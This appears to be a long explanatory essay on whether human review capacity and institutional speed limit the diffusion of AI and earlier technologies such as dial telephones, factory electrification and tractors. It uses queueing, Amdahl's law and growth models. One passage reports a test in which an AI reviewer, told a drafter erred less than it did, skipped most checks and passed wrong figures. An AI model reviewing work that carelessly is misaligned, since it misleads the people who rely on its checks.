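# Do human review and slow institutions limit how fast new technology is deployed?

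## What does it mean to say that people, not technology, set the pace?

Diffusion is the spread of a technology's use through an economy, together with the changes in firms, laws and habits that the use requires. It usually takes much longer than invention. Economists and sociologists have studied this delay since the mid-twentieth century, and artificial intelligence has revived an old disagreement about the cause. Some people think new technologies spread slowly because people and institutions must first check, approve and adapt to them, while others think the technologies are not yet good enough or cheap enough.

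The automatic telephone exchange is a well-documented case. In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch that connected callers without an operator. A few small telephone companies installed it, especially in rural exchanges that struggled to staff a switchboard around the clock. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, tested automatic switches for years, and by 1917 its engineers thought them good enough to recommend for large cities, where they expected to need 70–80% fewer operators. Yet dial service reached only 32% of AT&T's system by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and the company didn't convert its last manual exchange until June 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, reconstructed this history from company archives, census records and newspaper reports. They point out that AT&T took nearly a century even though it had capital,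 scale, its own equipment factory and a thorough knowledge of the switch.

Saying that people set the pace in such a case means that the switch would have spread sooner if managers, regulators and customers had moved faster, even if the machine was no better and no cheaper.

### Four stages

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a widely discussed account of such delays in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They divide the path from idea to economic effect into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. In slides based on the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives each stage its own measure and sources of delay.

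| Stage | What happens | Usual measure | What can slow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a new method, such as large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation | Developers turn the method into a product, such as an AI code editor | Trials of whether professionals work better with it | Unreliable output; the last stretch of fitting a product to real work |
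| Adoption | A person, team or firm decides to use the product | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Diffusion | Use spreads, and firms, laws and habits change to suit it | Economic statistics | Reorganisation; laws and norms |

Different people do the work at each stage, so faster progress at one stage may not speed up the next. Self-driving cars and AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, improved in much the same way, by repeatedly performing a task, collecting data and using it to perform better. This took AlphaZero a few hours, but it took self-driving cars more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could scale up each round on real roads.

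The stages also feed back into one another. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, stresses that inventors and product developers learn what they have to fix when people use their products. This makes it harder to separate delays caused by people from delays caused by technology. If hospitals wait ten years to try a tool, its developers go ten years without good data from the wards. To outsiders, the delay then looks like the fault of an immature product rather than a slow institution.

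The scheme shows where delays can arise, and few people would dispute it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up essay, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that many readers find their core thesis almost tautological. Their forecast that AI will take decades to transform the economy is a much stronger claim, and it depends on how much each stage limits the pace.

### Three candidate limits

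A search for causes has to ask what would need to change for deployment to speed up. There are three main candidates.

One limit on the speed of deployment is capability, which strictly means what a technology can do in a test or a controlled setting. Here it also includes price and reliability outside the test, because a tool that costs too much or fails in the field is not yet good enough for a buyer.

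Another is human review, in which a person checks a piece of work, a decision or a product before it takes effect. Checking that an output is right takes time and money (the verification cost), and the available reviewers can properly check only so much in a given time (their review capacity). Often the law or a professional rule also requires sign-off, which is approval by a person who is answerable for the result.

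The remaining candidate combines organisational change with institutional speed. Organisational change is the redesign of jobs, workflows, training and management. Institutional speed is how quickly a regulator, court, profession or large organisation can decide and change its rules. A commentary in Fortune (2025) makes a similar distinction between organisations and the rules, incentives and standards around them. The distinction matters because a firm can redesign its workflows when its managers choose to, but it cannot rewrite a licensing law. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising are plain.

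A hospital that wants software to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, could run into any of these. It may lack a good tool. Epic, a maker of hospital software, had a sepsis predictor that looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped physicians with false alerts. One of the model's inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the validation data contained part of the answer. Extra staff and faster approval would not have fixed the model. A different hospital may have a good tool but nobody free to look at its alerts. A third may have the tool and the staff, but be waiting for permission to use it or for its wards to agree on who responds to alerts at night.

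Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make the strongest theoretical case that human review limits how fast technology is deployed. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result still depends on human time. They use this to explain why the first popular AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. But where checking is scarce and competition is strong, they expect firms to deploy unverified work. So a shortage of reviewers slows deployment only where somebody, such as a court, an insurer or a careful customer, insists on review.

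The limits partly overlap. A more reliable tool needs less checking, so the same reviewers can cover more work. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) argues that coping with scattered knowledge, divided authority and colleagues who want different things is a separate, organisational kind of capability, and that AI systems differ in it. If that is right, some of what managers describe as a problem with their organisation is a weakness of the software, and a better system could overcome it without reorganisation.

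### How to tell which limit binds

The binding constraint is the one limit that, if loosened, would speed up the whole process now. We can find it by loosening one limit at a time, holding the others fixed, and checking whether deployment speeds up.

Suppose a hospital's software can draft reports on 500 scans a day, but its radiologists have time to check only 120 drafts, and its rules allow the software only in departments that produce 80 scans a day. The hospital will use the software on 80 scans a day, the smallest of the three figures, and neither a faster program nor another radiologist would raise that number. If the hospital then allows the software in departments that produce another 100 scans a day, use rises only to 120, because the radiologists can't check any more. Relaxing the rule has made review capacity the binding constraint instead.

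The uptake of OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, was close to a natural experiment. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that hardly anyone was using such models nearly a year after their first release. Use then rose sharply with GPT-5, which chose the type of model automatically. This suggests that product design and user habits had been limiting use, though GPT-5 was also a new model, which may explain part of the rise.

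Two limits can also bind together, and then the test misleads anyone who loosens only one. Feigenbaum and Gross model a firm in which one central task, such as switching calls, is part of every other activity. Each activity therefore involves two tasks, the central one and its own. Automating either task cuts the activity's unit cost by α/2. Using the same kind of technology for both, whether manual or automatic, cuts it by a further β because the two then fit together. The unit cost is thus 1 − β with everything manual, 1 − α/2 with only the central task automated, and 1 − α − β with everything automated. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.15, and ignoring installation costs, automating only the switchboard raises the unit cost from 0.85 to 0.90, so a manager who tried that alone would conclude that it did not work. Automating the rest as well lowers the cost to 0.65.

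AT&T's "rest" was a long list of changes. Callers in large cities asked the operator for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number, but the dial sent only digits, so the company had to put letters on it. It also had to issue new telephones and directories, find other ways to record calls for billing, and teach the public to dial. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) summarises an older theory of adoption with the same conclusion in more general form, that a superior technology in an unprepared organisation can do worse than an inferior technology in a prepared one.

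The main limit on automatic switching also seems to have changed at least twice. In the early 1900s it was largely the machine, since AT&T's pilots showed no material savings and no better service than operators gave. Adapting the machine and the business to each other then took years, partly overlapping with the technical work. After that, the limit was mostly financial. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, which is more than a billion for 45,000 subscribers, and in Feigenbaum and Gross's account the savings from automation grow roughly with the square of the network's size. A town with a tenth of a city's subscribers would therefore save about a hundredth as much. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in their sample had at least partly switched, compared with 7% of those outside the largest 500. The claim that people set the pace fits the years of adaptation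 much better than the periods before and after.

A time lag alone is therefore weak evidence for any particular limit, since any of them could have produced the ninety years between invention and completion. The lag in AI's economic effects is just as ambiguous. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that people who expect rapid diffusion are not troubled by it, because electricity also took decades to produce measurable productivity gains. Comparisons between countries are more informative. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia took from 1912 to 1991. State postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so AT&T's position as a regulated private monopoly probably does not explain much of the American delay.

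Surveys of "barriers" have a different weakness. *Position* (2026), a paper on forecasting AI's effects on work, lists costs, complementary investments, data, governance, managers' beliefs, workers' acceptance and the quality of output among the things that shape use. A survey can measure how many managers name each item, but not which item would make a difference if it disappeared. A manager in the invented hospital could be right that the software is slow, even though a faster version would not increase the number of scans. Respondents also know most about the obstacles they have already met, so a firm still waiting for its lawyers can't know whether it employs enough reviewers.

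### Adoption and intensity of use

Any test of this kind also needs a measure of deployment. The two common measures are adoption and intensity of use, and they can give opposite results. Adoption is the decision to use a technology, which surveys usually report as the share of people or firms that have decided to use it. Intensity of use is how much they use it, measured in hours, tasks or spending.

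Imagine 1,000 office workers who each work 40 hours a week, or 40,000 hours in all. In the first year, 100 of them use a new tool for half an hour a week each. In the second year, 400 do, again for half an hour each. Adoption has quadrupled, but the tool still accounts for only 200 hours a week, or 0.5% of the total. In the third year, the number of users rises to 440, and each now spends five hours a week with the tool. Judged by the number of users, which grew by only 10%, the technology appears to be levelling off, even though weekly hours of use jumped from 200 to 2,200.

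The essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute applies this distinction to a popular comparison. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers reached 20% in three years. But a computer was expensive and a chatbot costs little or nothing to try, and the same survey put AI's share of working hours in August 2024 at only 0.5–3.5%. Measured by hours, AI may have spread more slowly than the computer did. Growth can also come from existing users. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found in OpenAI's own records that the text ChatGPT produced for business customers grew nearly fourfold between June 2025 and March 2026 within firms that had already signed up. A firm may also count as an adopter even if it uses AI very narrowly. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of American firms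 with AI used it in three or fewer business functions.

What appears to set the pace depends on whether we measure adoption or intensity of use. One employee can adopt a chatbot in an afternoon. Heavy use produces more output to check and more reason to reorganise jobs, so review and reorganisation could limit intensity even while adoption rises quickly. The same pattern would appear if the tool were useful for only a few tasks.

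### The main answers

Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions limit how fast AI spreads, and that better AI will not by itself remove those limits. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls that explanation "cope". He attributes the slow spread to the models of the time, which lacked the capabilities needed for broad economic value, and points out that firms absorb new human employees all the time. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that the institutional limit is real but temporary, either because AI adapts itself to the job or because bold adopters out-compete cautious ones.

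## How can a fixed capacity for review hold back a much faster process?

Suppose a translator needs six hours to translate a long contract and a colleague needs four hours to check the result. If software makes the translating ten times faster, that step takes 36 minutes, but the checking still takes four hours. The whole job then takes 4.6 hours instead of ten, so it is about 2.2 times faster. Even if the software worked instantly, the job would still take four hours, so the most it could speed up is 2.5 times.

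Amdahl's law describes how a slow step limits a faster process. Gene Amdahl, a computer engineer, argued in 1967 that extra processors can't speed up the parts of a computation that have to run one after another. If the work that took a share p of the original time becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. With p = 0.6 and s = 10, that is 1/0.46, or about 2.2. As s grows, the result approaches 1/(1 − p), which depends only on the slow part's share of the original time.

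The law also shows that speeding up the checking would now save more time than speeding up the translation further. Translating a hundred times faster instead of ten times saves another 32 minutes, whereas halving the checking time saves two hours. Checking has grown from 40% to 87% of the working time, so the people who do the job may well feel that review has become a burden, even though each contract needs no more of it than before.

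*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) adapts the law to AI assistants. If a task takes H minutes by hand, and someone with an assistant spends P minutes giving instructions, L minutes waiting and V minutes checking, the speed-up can't exceed H/(P + L + V). Accuracy benchmarks don't measure any of these three times.

### Review and repair in professional work

OpenAI has estimated how much of a raw speed-up remains after expert review. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from the work of experienced professionals in 44 occupations, along with the spreadsheet, slide deck or other product that each task called for. Other experts in the same occupation then compared an AI model's product with the human one, as far as possible without knowing which was which.

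On the 220 tasks in the public subset, a professional took 404 minutes on average. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, took about four and a half minutes, 90 times faster. But an expert took 109 minutes to assess GPT-5's work, and preferred it to the professional's only 39% of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the expected time for an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if the result falls short. That time is M + R + (1 − w)H, where M is the model's time, R the review time, w the share of comparisons that the model wins and H the time by hand. For GPT-5 this is 4.5 + 109 + 246, or about 360 minutes, so the 90-fold speed-up shrinks to 1.12-fold. An expert who keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough needs (M + R)/w minutes, about 291, and works 1.39 times as fast as without the model.

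Under the formula, a single try saves time only if w is greater than (M + R)/H, which is about 28% here. GPT-4o, an older model, produced its work 327 times faster than a professional but won only 12.5% of the comparisons, so an expert who tried it once would have worked at 0.87 times the normal speed.

On these tasks in 2025, however, the model's capability limited these small gains more than review did. Of GPT-5's 360 minutes, 246 went on redoing work that fell short. If review had taken no time, the speed-up would still have been only about 1.6. If the model had never failed and review had still taken 109 minutes, the speed-up would have been 3.6, the ceiling Lijo calculates.

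As models improve, less work has to be redone, so review makes up more of the total time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*, from December 2025, reports that the model won or tied 70.9% of comparisons and worked more than 11 times as fast as professionals. With these figures and the old review time, the same formula gives at most 37 minutes for the model, 109 for review and about 118 for redoing failed work, a speed-up of roughly 1.5 times. Review now takes almost as long as redoing failed work, though part of the improvement comes from counting ties as successes, which the earlier figures did not do.

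The calculation probably understates the models' speed-up in some respects. Experts who re-examined GPT-5's losing products most often called them acceptable but weaker, and rated only about 29% bad or catastrophic. If an expert redid only those, the speed-up would be about 2.2. An ordinary check might also take less than 109 minutes, since the graders had to rank at least two products and write out their reasons. Human work needs review too, which Patwardhan and colleagues leave out. But they also leave out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, and experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures catastrophic.

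### Better drafts and checking time

The ceiling would rise if better drafts needed less checking. Lijo models this with a formula from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden things. A reviewer who spends V minutes on a faulty draft finds the fault with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. Repairing a fault takes R minutes, and missing it adds c minutes of work later. If a share q of drafts is faulty, the reviewer minimizes the total time lost by checking each draft for κ ln(q/q₀) minutes, where q₀ = κ/(c − R). When q is below q₀, checking takes more time than it saves.

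In Lijo's example κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, which makes q₀, the error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile, about 0.85%. If 20% of drafts are faulty, the reviewer should spend about 16 minutes on each. If the software improves tenfold, so that only 2% are faulty, the reviewer should spend about 4. Every tenfold improvement saves the same 11.5 minutes until checking stops being worthwhile. But because the reviewer responds to better drafts by checking less, about 0.85% of drafts still go out with a fault until the software's own error rate falls below q₀.

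Showing that the fault rate has fallen that far also takes a lot of review. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.85% of drafts are faulty, an organisation has to audit 352 drafts of that kind and find no faults. The exact results depend on the search formula, and Lijo has not tested them on people, but they suggest that a firm short of reviewers might gain more from drafts that are easy to check, with sources or tests attached, than from a slightly more accurate model.

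### Queues

So far we have assumed that a reviewer can start on each job immediately. In practice, work often has to wait, and the wait can be much longer than the review itself.

The simplest model in queueing theory has one reviewer, items that arrive at random and checking times that vary at random. If the reviewer can check μ items a day and λ items arrive, an item spends 1/(μ − λ) days in the system on average, including both the wait and the check. With a capacity of ten a day:

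| Arrivals per day | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average days in the system | Average items in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 | 9 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 | 99 |

Waits grow so steeply because a reviewer can't use idle time on Monday to handle work that arrives on Thursday. The backlog from a busy period soon clears if reviewers have plenty of spare capacity, but if they have hardly any, it is still there when the next busy period begins.

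The last column follows from Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961. The average number of items in a system equals the arrival rate times the average time each item spends there, or L = λW. The law holds for almost any system that is not steadily filling up or emptying, regardless of the order in which items are handled. If an office has 300 applications in hand and receives and decides ten a day, an application takes 30 days on average. The office can calculate this without tracking individual applications.

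If a reviewer can handle ten items a day and more than ten arrive, the backlog keeps growing instead of settling around a stable average. At 12 arrivals a day, it grows by two items a day and reaches 500 after 250 working days, which is 50 days' work for the reviewer.

A faster producer can make delivery slower because work queues for review, an effect that Amdahl's law leaves out. If software raises the translators' output from 5 contracts a day to 9.9, customers receive almost twice as many contracts, but each contract spends ten days at the checking stage instead of a fifth of a day. Faulty work adds to the reviewers' load. If they return 30% of the items they check, and every returned item needs another check, then seven new items a day require 7/0.7 = 10 checks a day, which is the reviewers' whole capacity.

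Because delays rise so steeply near full capacity, a small increase in capacity can shorten them a great deal. At 9.9 arrivals a day, a reviewer who can check 11 items instead of ten cuts the long-run average delay from ten days to 0.9. A long queue is therefore poor evidence that an organisation needs many more reviewers. Real reviewers take urgent items first and hurry when the pile grows, so the figures in the table are only a guide to how delays behave near full capacity.

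### Weak links in a whole economy

Growth economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies. They focus on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. When σ is below one, every task is essential and the scarcest task limits total output. In a 2019 model of AI as automation, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found that such bottlenecks may limit growth, but that growth could become explosive if AI took over all the tasks in producing both goods and ideas.

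Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, develop the idea and try to measure it. For two tasks with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, their formula reduces to output = 1/(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the amounts of each task. If making and checking are both 10, output is 5. Raising making to 100 raises output to 9.1, and output stays below 10 however much making increases. This is another form of Amdahl's law. With a lower σ, the slow task would limit output even more.

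In Jones and Tonetti's model, if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Software is about 2% of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2% if σ is 0.5. With the same σ, infinite productivity at cognitive work worth a third of GDP would raise GDP by half. The gain from cognitive work would be less than a fifth with σ = 0.3, the value they prefer, while output would more than triple with σ = 0.75.

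So a great deal depends on σ. One argument that it is low comes from spending on computing. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of income in American private business has fallen from about 4.3% in the late 1990s to 3.0%. If σ were high, meaning that computing could easily replace other inputs, computing's share should have grown as it became cheap.

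Jones and Tonetti's main historical estimate is that American private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Most of the growth came from moving more tasks to machines rather than from improving machines at tasks they already did. The estimate is preliminary and relies on ChatGPT's classification of which tasks were automatic in each decade. With σ = 0.1, the loss falls to 57%. If automation went only half as fast as that classification implies, the estimated lead of machines over people in yearly productivity growth shrinks from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

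Any task that improves slowly can be a weak link, not only review. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, mentions deciding which matrix a computer should invert or which hypothesis to test. A task stops being a weak link once a machine can do it well. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), accepts the model but expects machines to take over nearly all the tasks that matter for growth by about 2030, after which the limits would be things like energy. The disagreement is more about timing than mechanism, since growth in Jones and Tonetti's model can also take off once the last weak links are gone.

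When the slow task is review, the more doubtful assumption is that it can't be skipped. Unlike a builder, who can't put up walls without foundations, a firm can release a report that nobody has read.

### When firms can skip the check

A fixed capacity for review can hold back a faster process in the model by Catalini and colleagues, where automation gets cheaper while checking still takes human time. The model ranks tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. Automating a task ranked i costs i/K, where K stands for computing power and accumulated knowledge, and a firm gains by automating if that cost is below the wage, w. Checking the result costs w × t/S, where t is the time it takes to find out whether the result is good and S is the reviewers' stock of experience. That time is milliseconds for code that fails to compile and years for a venture-capital investment. A firm can afford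 the check if it costs less than the firm's verification budget, B.

All work falls into four zones, depending on which of these two conditions it meets. Suppose AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) can cheaply do 70% of tasks, people can afford to check 50%, and 40% meet both conditions. The last column of the table shows what happens if agents become able to do every task cheaply but people can check no more than before.

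| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Share of tasks at first | Share if agents can do everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | 40% | 50% |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | 30% | 50% |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | 10% | 0% |
| Pure tacit | No | No | 20% | 0% |

The verifiable share is the 40% of tasks in the safe industrial zone. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. It starts at 20 percentage points and ends at 50. The initial gap is smaller than the runaway risk zone because it also subtracts the artisan tasks, which people can check but agents can't yet do cheaply.

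The unverified work that Catalini and colleagues expect firms to deploy falls in the runaway risk zone. There, a firm saves on wages and bears only part of the damage when something goes wrong, while customers and the public bear the rest. Lijo's formula shows how strong the incentive to skip review can be. In the example above, where a missed fault led to a loss of 600 minutes, it made sense to stop checking once fewer than 0.85% of drafts were faulty. If the firm bears only 60 of those minutes, the threshold rises to 5/(60 − 10), or 10%, so it would release drafts unread even if nearly one in ten were faulty.

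In the model, scarce review limits the useful output of agents more than their deployment, because only verified work counts as productive. Unverified work still uses resources, and the harm it does may stay hidden for years. Laws that make firms pay for damage raise B, because they make checking worth more to firms. This moves tasks out of the runaway risk zone. The laws also give reviewers back some of their power to slow deployment.

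Catalini and colleagues don't calibrate the model to data, so it gives no estimate of how large the runaway risk zone is today or how fast it is growing. The widening gap also results largely from their assumption that more computing power makes every task cheaper to automate but doesn't by itself make checking cheaper. They accept that better monitoring tools could make checking cheaper and narrow the gap. But they also expect reviewers to have less experience as machines take over the routine work that juniors learn from.

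### When output outruns review

A reviewer who spends 48 minutes on each item can check ten in an eight-hour day. If 20 items a day begin to arrive, a backlog builds up, review becomes less thorough, or something else does the checking.

If the reviewer keeps spending 48 minutes on each item, the backlog grows by ten items a day until someone hires more reviewers or tells the producers to slow down. Limiting how much producers may submit shortens the visible queue, but the unfinished work then waits with the producers.

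If the reviewer tries to keep up, each item now gets only 24 minutes. Suppose a fifth of the items are faulty and finding a fault takes 20 minutes on average. By the search formula, the share of faults the reviewer misses rises from 9% to 30%. Output doubles, but the number of faulty items that get through rises more than sixfold, from about one every five or six days to more than one a day. A manager who watches only the speed of deployment would not notice the bottleneck.

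Reviewers can also check less because they trust the software too much. In Lijo's example, someone who thinks faults are ten times rarer than they are spends about 12 fewer minutes on each task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed faults are found, provided the true fault rate is above 8.5%. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked short briefs against company filings. When told that the drafter made a tenth of its actual errors, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Human reviewers may behave differently.

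The remaining option is for someone or something else to do the checking. Automatic tests can check whatever someone has defined in advance, and a second AI system might check more, although it may miss the same faults as the first. The human reviewer then needs to see only what these checks can't settle. Customers can also end up doing the checking when they find faults after release, and the time they spend on this doesn't appear in the firm's accounts.

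## Did past technologies spread slowly because organisations were slow or because the technology was not ready?

American factories began to run machines on electricity in about 1883, but manufacturing productivity did not start to grow quickly until after 1919. The economist Paul David made this delay famous at the end of the 1980s, when companies were buying many computers but measured productivity was hardly rising. *Computer And Dynamo* compared the computer to the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. Both had so many uses that whole ways of working formed around them, which took time.

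### Electric factories

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructed factories' switch to electricity from the reports of engineers and factory owners at the time. Before electricity, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove a whole factory. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the entire factory.

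At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, one motor turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. Electricity let a mill like this use water power from a distance, but work on the factory floor did not change.

In the 1890s some factories divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in perhaps 40 shops. With this "group drive", a factory could switch off idle departments, or put departments in separate wings that a single line of shafting could hardly have reached. Group drive typically used 20–25% less coal, but fuel made up only about 0.5–3% of production costs, so the saving on power was never a strong reason to rebuild a factory.

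The larger gains came from "unit drive", which put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts. Machines could then be arranged in the order the work followed. Overhead cranes could move through the space that shafts and belts had filled, rooms became brighter and cleaner, and a growing firm could add a department without rehanging shafts. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

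Devine's figures show how far the gain in productivity lagged behind the spread of motors:

| Year | Electric share of the power that drove machines | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | Just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

By 1919 electricity drove more than half of factory machinery, yet output per hour had risen only 28% in the previous twenty years. It rose 72% in the next ten. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for four decades, rose by half over the same ten years. Devine links both gains to unit drive (a separate motor for each machine), which became the most common arrangement only in the late 1910s and the 1920s. The link is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Nobody collected full statistics on which arrangement factories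 used, so Devine dated the spread of unit drive from textbooks, debates at engineering societies and the design of machine tools.

Managers' failure to see what motors could do may explain the delay in the 1880s and early 1890s, when most of them thought of electricity as a way to bring power to the factory. But engineers were arguing about individual motors by 1895, and by 1904 most observers expected nearly all large tools to get their own, so ignorance can't explain much of the rest of the forty-year delay.

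Some of the delay came from the equipment. Toolmakers had always built their machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their products to individual motors. A textbook from 1928 still described built-in motors as a trend. Direct-current motors could run at different speeds but were expensive and needed a lot of attention, while the cheaper and simpler alternating-current motors ran well at only one speed. Giving each machine its own motor also required five to seven times as much motor capacity as driving a group of machines from one motor, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load.

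Electricity was hard to buy. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, which many small firms could not afford to do. The steam turbine then made utility power much cheaper, and by 1919 utilities supplied 57% of factories' motor capacity.

Old factories changed last because few owners would scrap shafts and engines that still worked. One shoe factory in Maine kept its line shafts until 1962. A well-run firm might make the same choice, since waiting can be cheaper than replacing equipment with years of life left, so the delay may not have been due to organisational inertia.

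The need to reorganise therefore explains quite well why the first half of the conversion to electricity raised productivity so little. It explains less well why individual motors took until the 1920s to become common, since suitable tools and cheap power had become available only shortly before.

### Computers and the productivity J-curve

According to Feigenbaum and Gross's summary, Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found in 2002 that firms' productive use of information technology went together with intangible investments, including changes in how they organised work. If computers and reorganisation complement each other, a computer is worth less to a firm that keeps its old jobs and routines. In 2021, Brynjolfsson, Wang Jin and Kristina McElheran found a similar pattern for software that makes predictions from data. The gains depended on a firm's production strategy,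 its other investments in computing and the education of its workers.

However, comparisons between firms leave some doubt about the cause. Good managers may be better at both choosing computers and organising work. In that case, a badly run firm would not get the same results by copying a well-run firm's structure.

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson used the idea to explain why a useful technology can seem to do nothing for years, or even to do harm. They call the pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first dips and then climbs. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a day. It buys computers and moves ten workers to redesigning routines and training their colleagues. Output drops to 90 units, and measured productivity falls by 10%, because the statistics include the ten workers' hours as an input but leave out the valuable new routines as an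 output. Once the ten return to their old jobs, the 100 workers make 125 units a day, and measured productivity rises by 39% from its low point. That exaggerates the improvement, because the extra output comes partly from an investment that nobody recorded.

The J-curve is a theory about measured productivity, so it does not show that firms are slow to use a technology. Measured productivity could stay flat even if firms were installing computers and retraining people as fast as they could. The theory also treats reorganisation as an investment, like buying the computers. A firm that delays reorganising may be slow to decide, or may have worked out that the investment would not yet pay off.

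Some economists doubted that electrification had much in common with computing. David later answered them with more historical evidence and argued that explanations of the productivity puzzle that others treated as alternatives could all be true at once.

### Everything around the switchboard

AT&T's switchboards are a better test of the organisational explanation, because the company built its own equipment and could fit it to its needs. In a large exchange, the operator who answered a call took the caller's instructions and usually passed the call to a second operator, who rang the other telephone. The first operator also timed the call, wrote the ticket for the bill and helped callers who had the wrong number or needed the police. An automatic switch only connected calls, so the company had to find other ways to do the operators' other work.

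AT&T also had to prepare each exchange for the changeover. It rewired the building or put up a new one, and it needed special switchboards to pass calls between automatic and manual exchanges. In the last few months before the changeover, it hired operators for jobs that were about to disappear. Automation also replaced much of the company's spending on wages with spending on equipment, and the company could not adjust its prices to match without permission from regulators.

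Feigenbaum and Gross measured part of this reorganisation with census records from 1910 to 1940. They compared 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which switched to dial service before the 1940 census. They allowed for differences in population and trends in each state. After a switch, the number of operators fell by nearly half and total employment in the telephone industry fell by about 30%. The companies hired more clerks and mechanics and replaced some electricians with electrical engineers. The operators who stayed were older on average, probably because the remaining calls needed more experience.

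These figures show that reorganisation accompanied automation, but not that it caused the delay. Comparing AT&T with its rivals offers more direct evidence about the cause. In 1904 AT&T's engineers studied automatic exchanges that independent companies were already running in Chicago, Dayton, Grand Rapids and two cities in Massachusetts. AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until 1919. For those fifteen years, some companies found automatic switching good enough to use while AT&T, the largest, did not.

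Part of the reason may be that AT&T had built more of its business around operators. But its operators were also fast and accurate, and automatic switches took about another decade to match them. A new technology can be ready for some firms but not for those that already have something as good.

Feigenbaum and Gross's model of the firm suggests that a better machine can make up for a poor fit with the rest of the business. When α, the saving from automation, is 0.2, automating only the switchboard raises the unit cost from 0.85 to 0.90. If engineers improve the switch until α is 0.4, automating it alone lowers the cost from 0.85 to 0.80. The firm saves more if it also reorganises, which brings the cost down to 0.45, but it no longer has to wait until it can make both changes at once. In this model, organisational obstacles therefore raise the standard that the technology has to meet.

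Reorganisation also became easier with practice. AT&T developed a standard procedure for converting an exchange, and most smaller cities could switch all at once. The order in which cities switched then depended mainly on their size. A city with twice the population of another had a 12.5% higher probability of switching before 1940. Cities where more young women already had jobs did not switch sooner, which is evidence against the idea that local labour shortages decided the order.

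### Tractors

Some economists think slow adoption often needs no organisational explanation, because buyers wait when waiting benefits them. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri argue this for the farm tractor, a standard example of a good machine that spread slowly. American farms still had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920, and the number did not fall to about three million until 1960.

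After inflation, an average tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, so farmers seemingly should have bought tractors just as quickly in the 1920s. The historian Sally Clarke estimated that in 1929, half of the Corn Belt farmers who should have bought a tractor had not. She thought that farmers had trouble borrowing. Warren Whatley found that plantations that relied on tenant farmers organised work in a way that discouraged the use of tractors.

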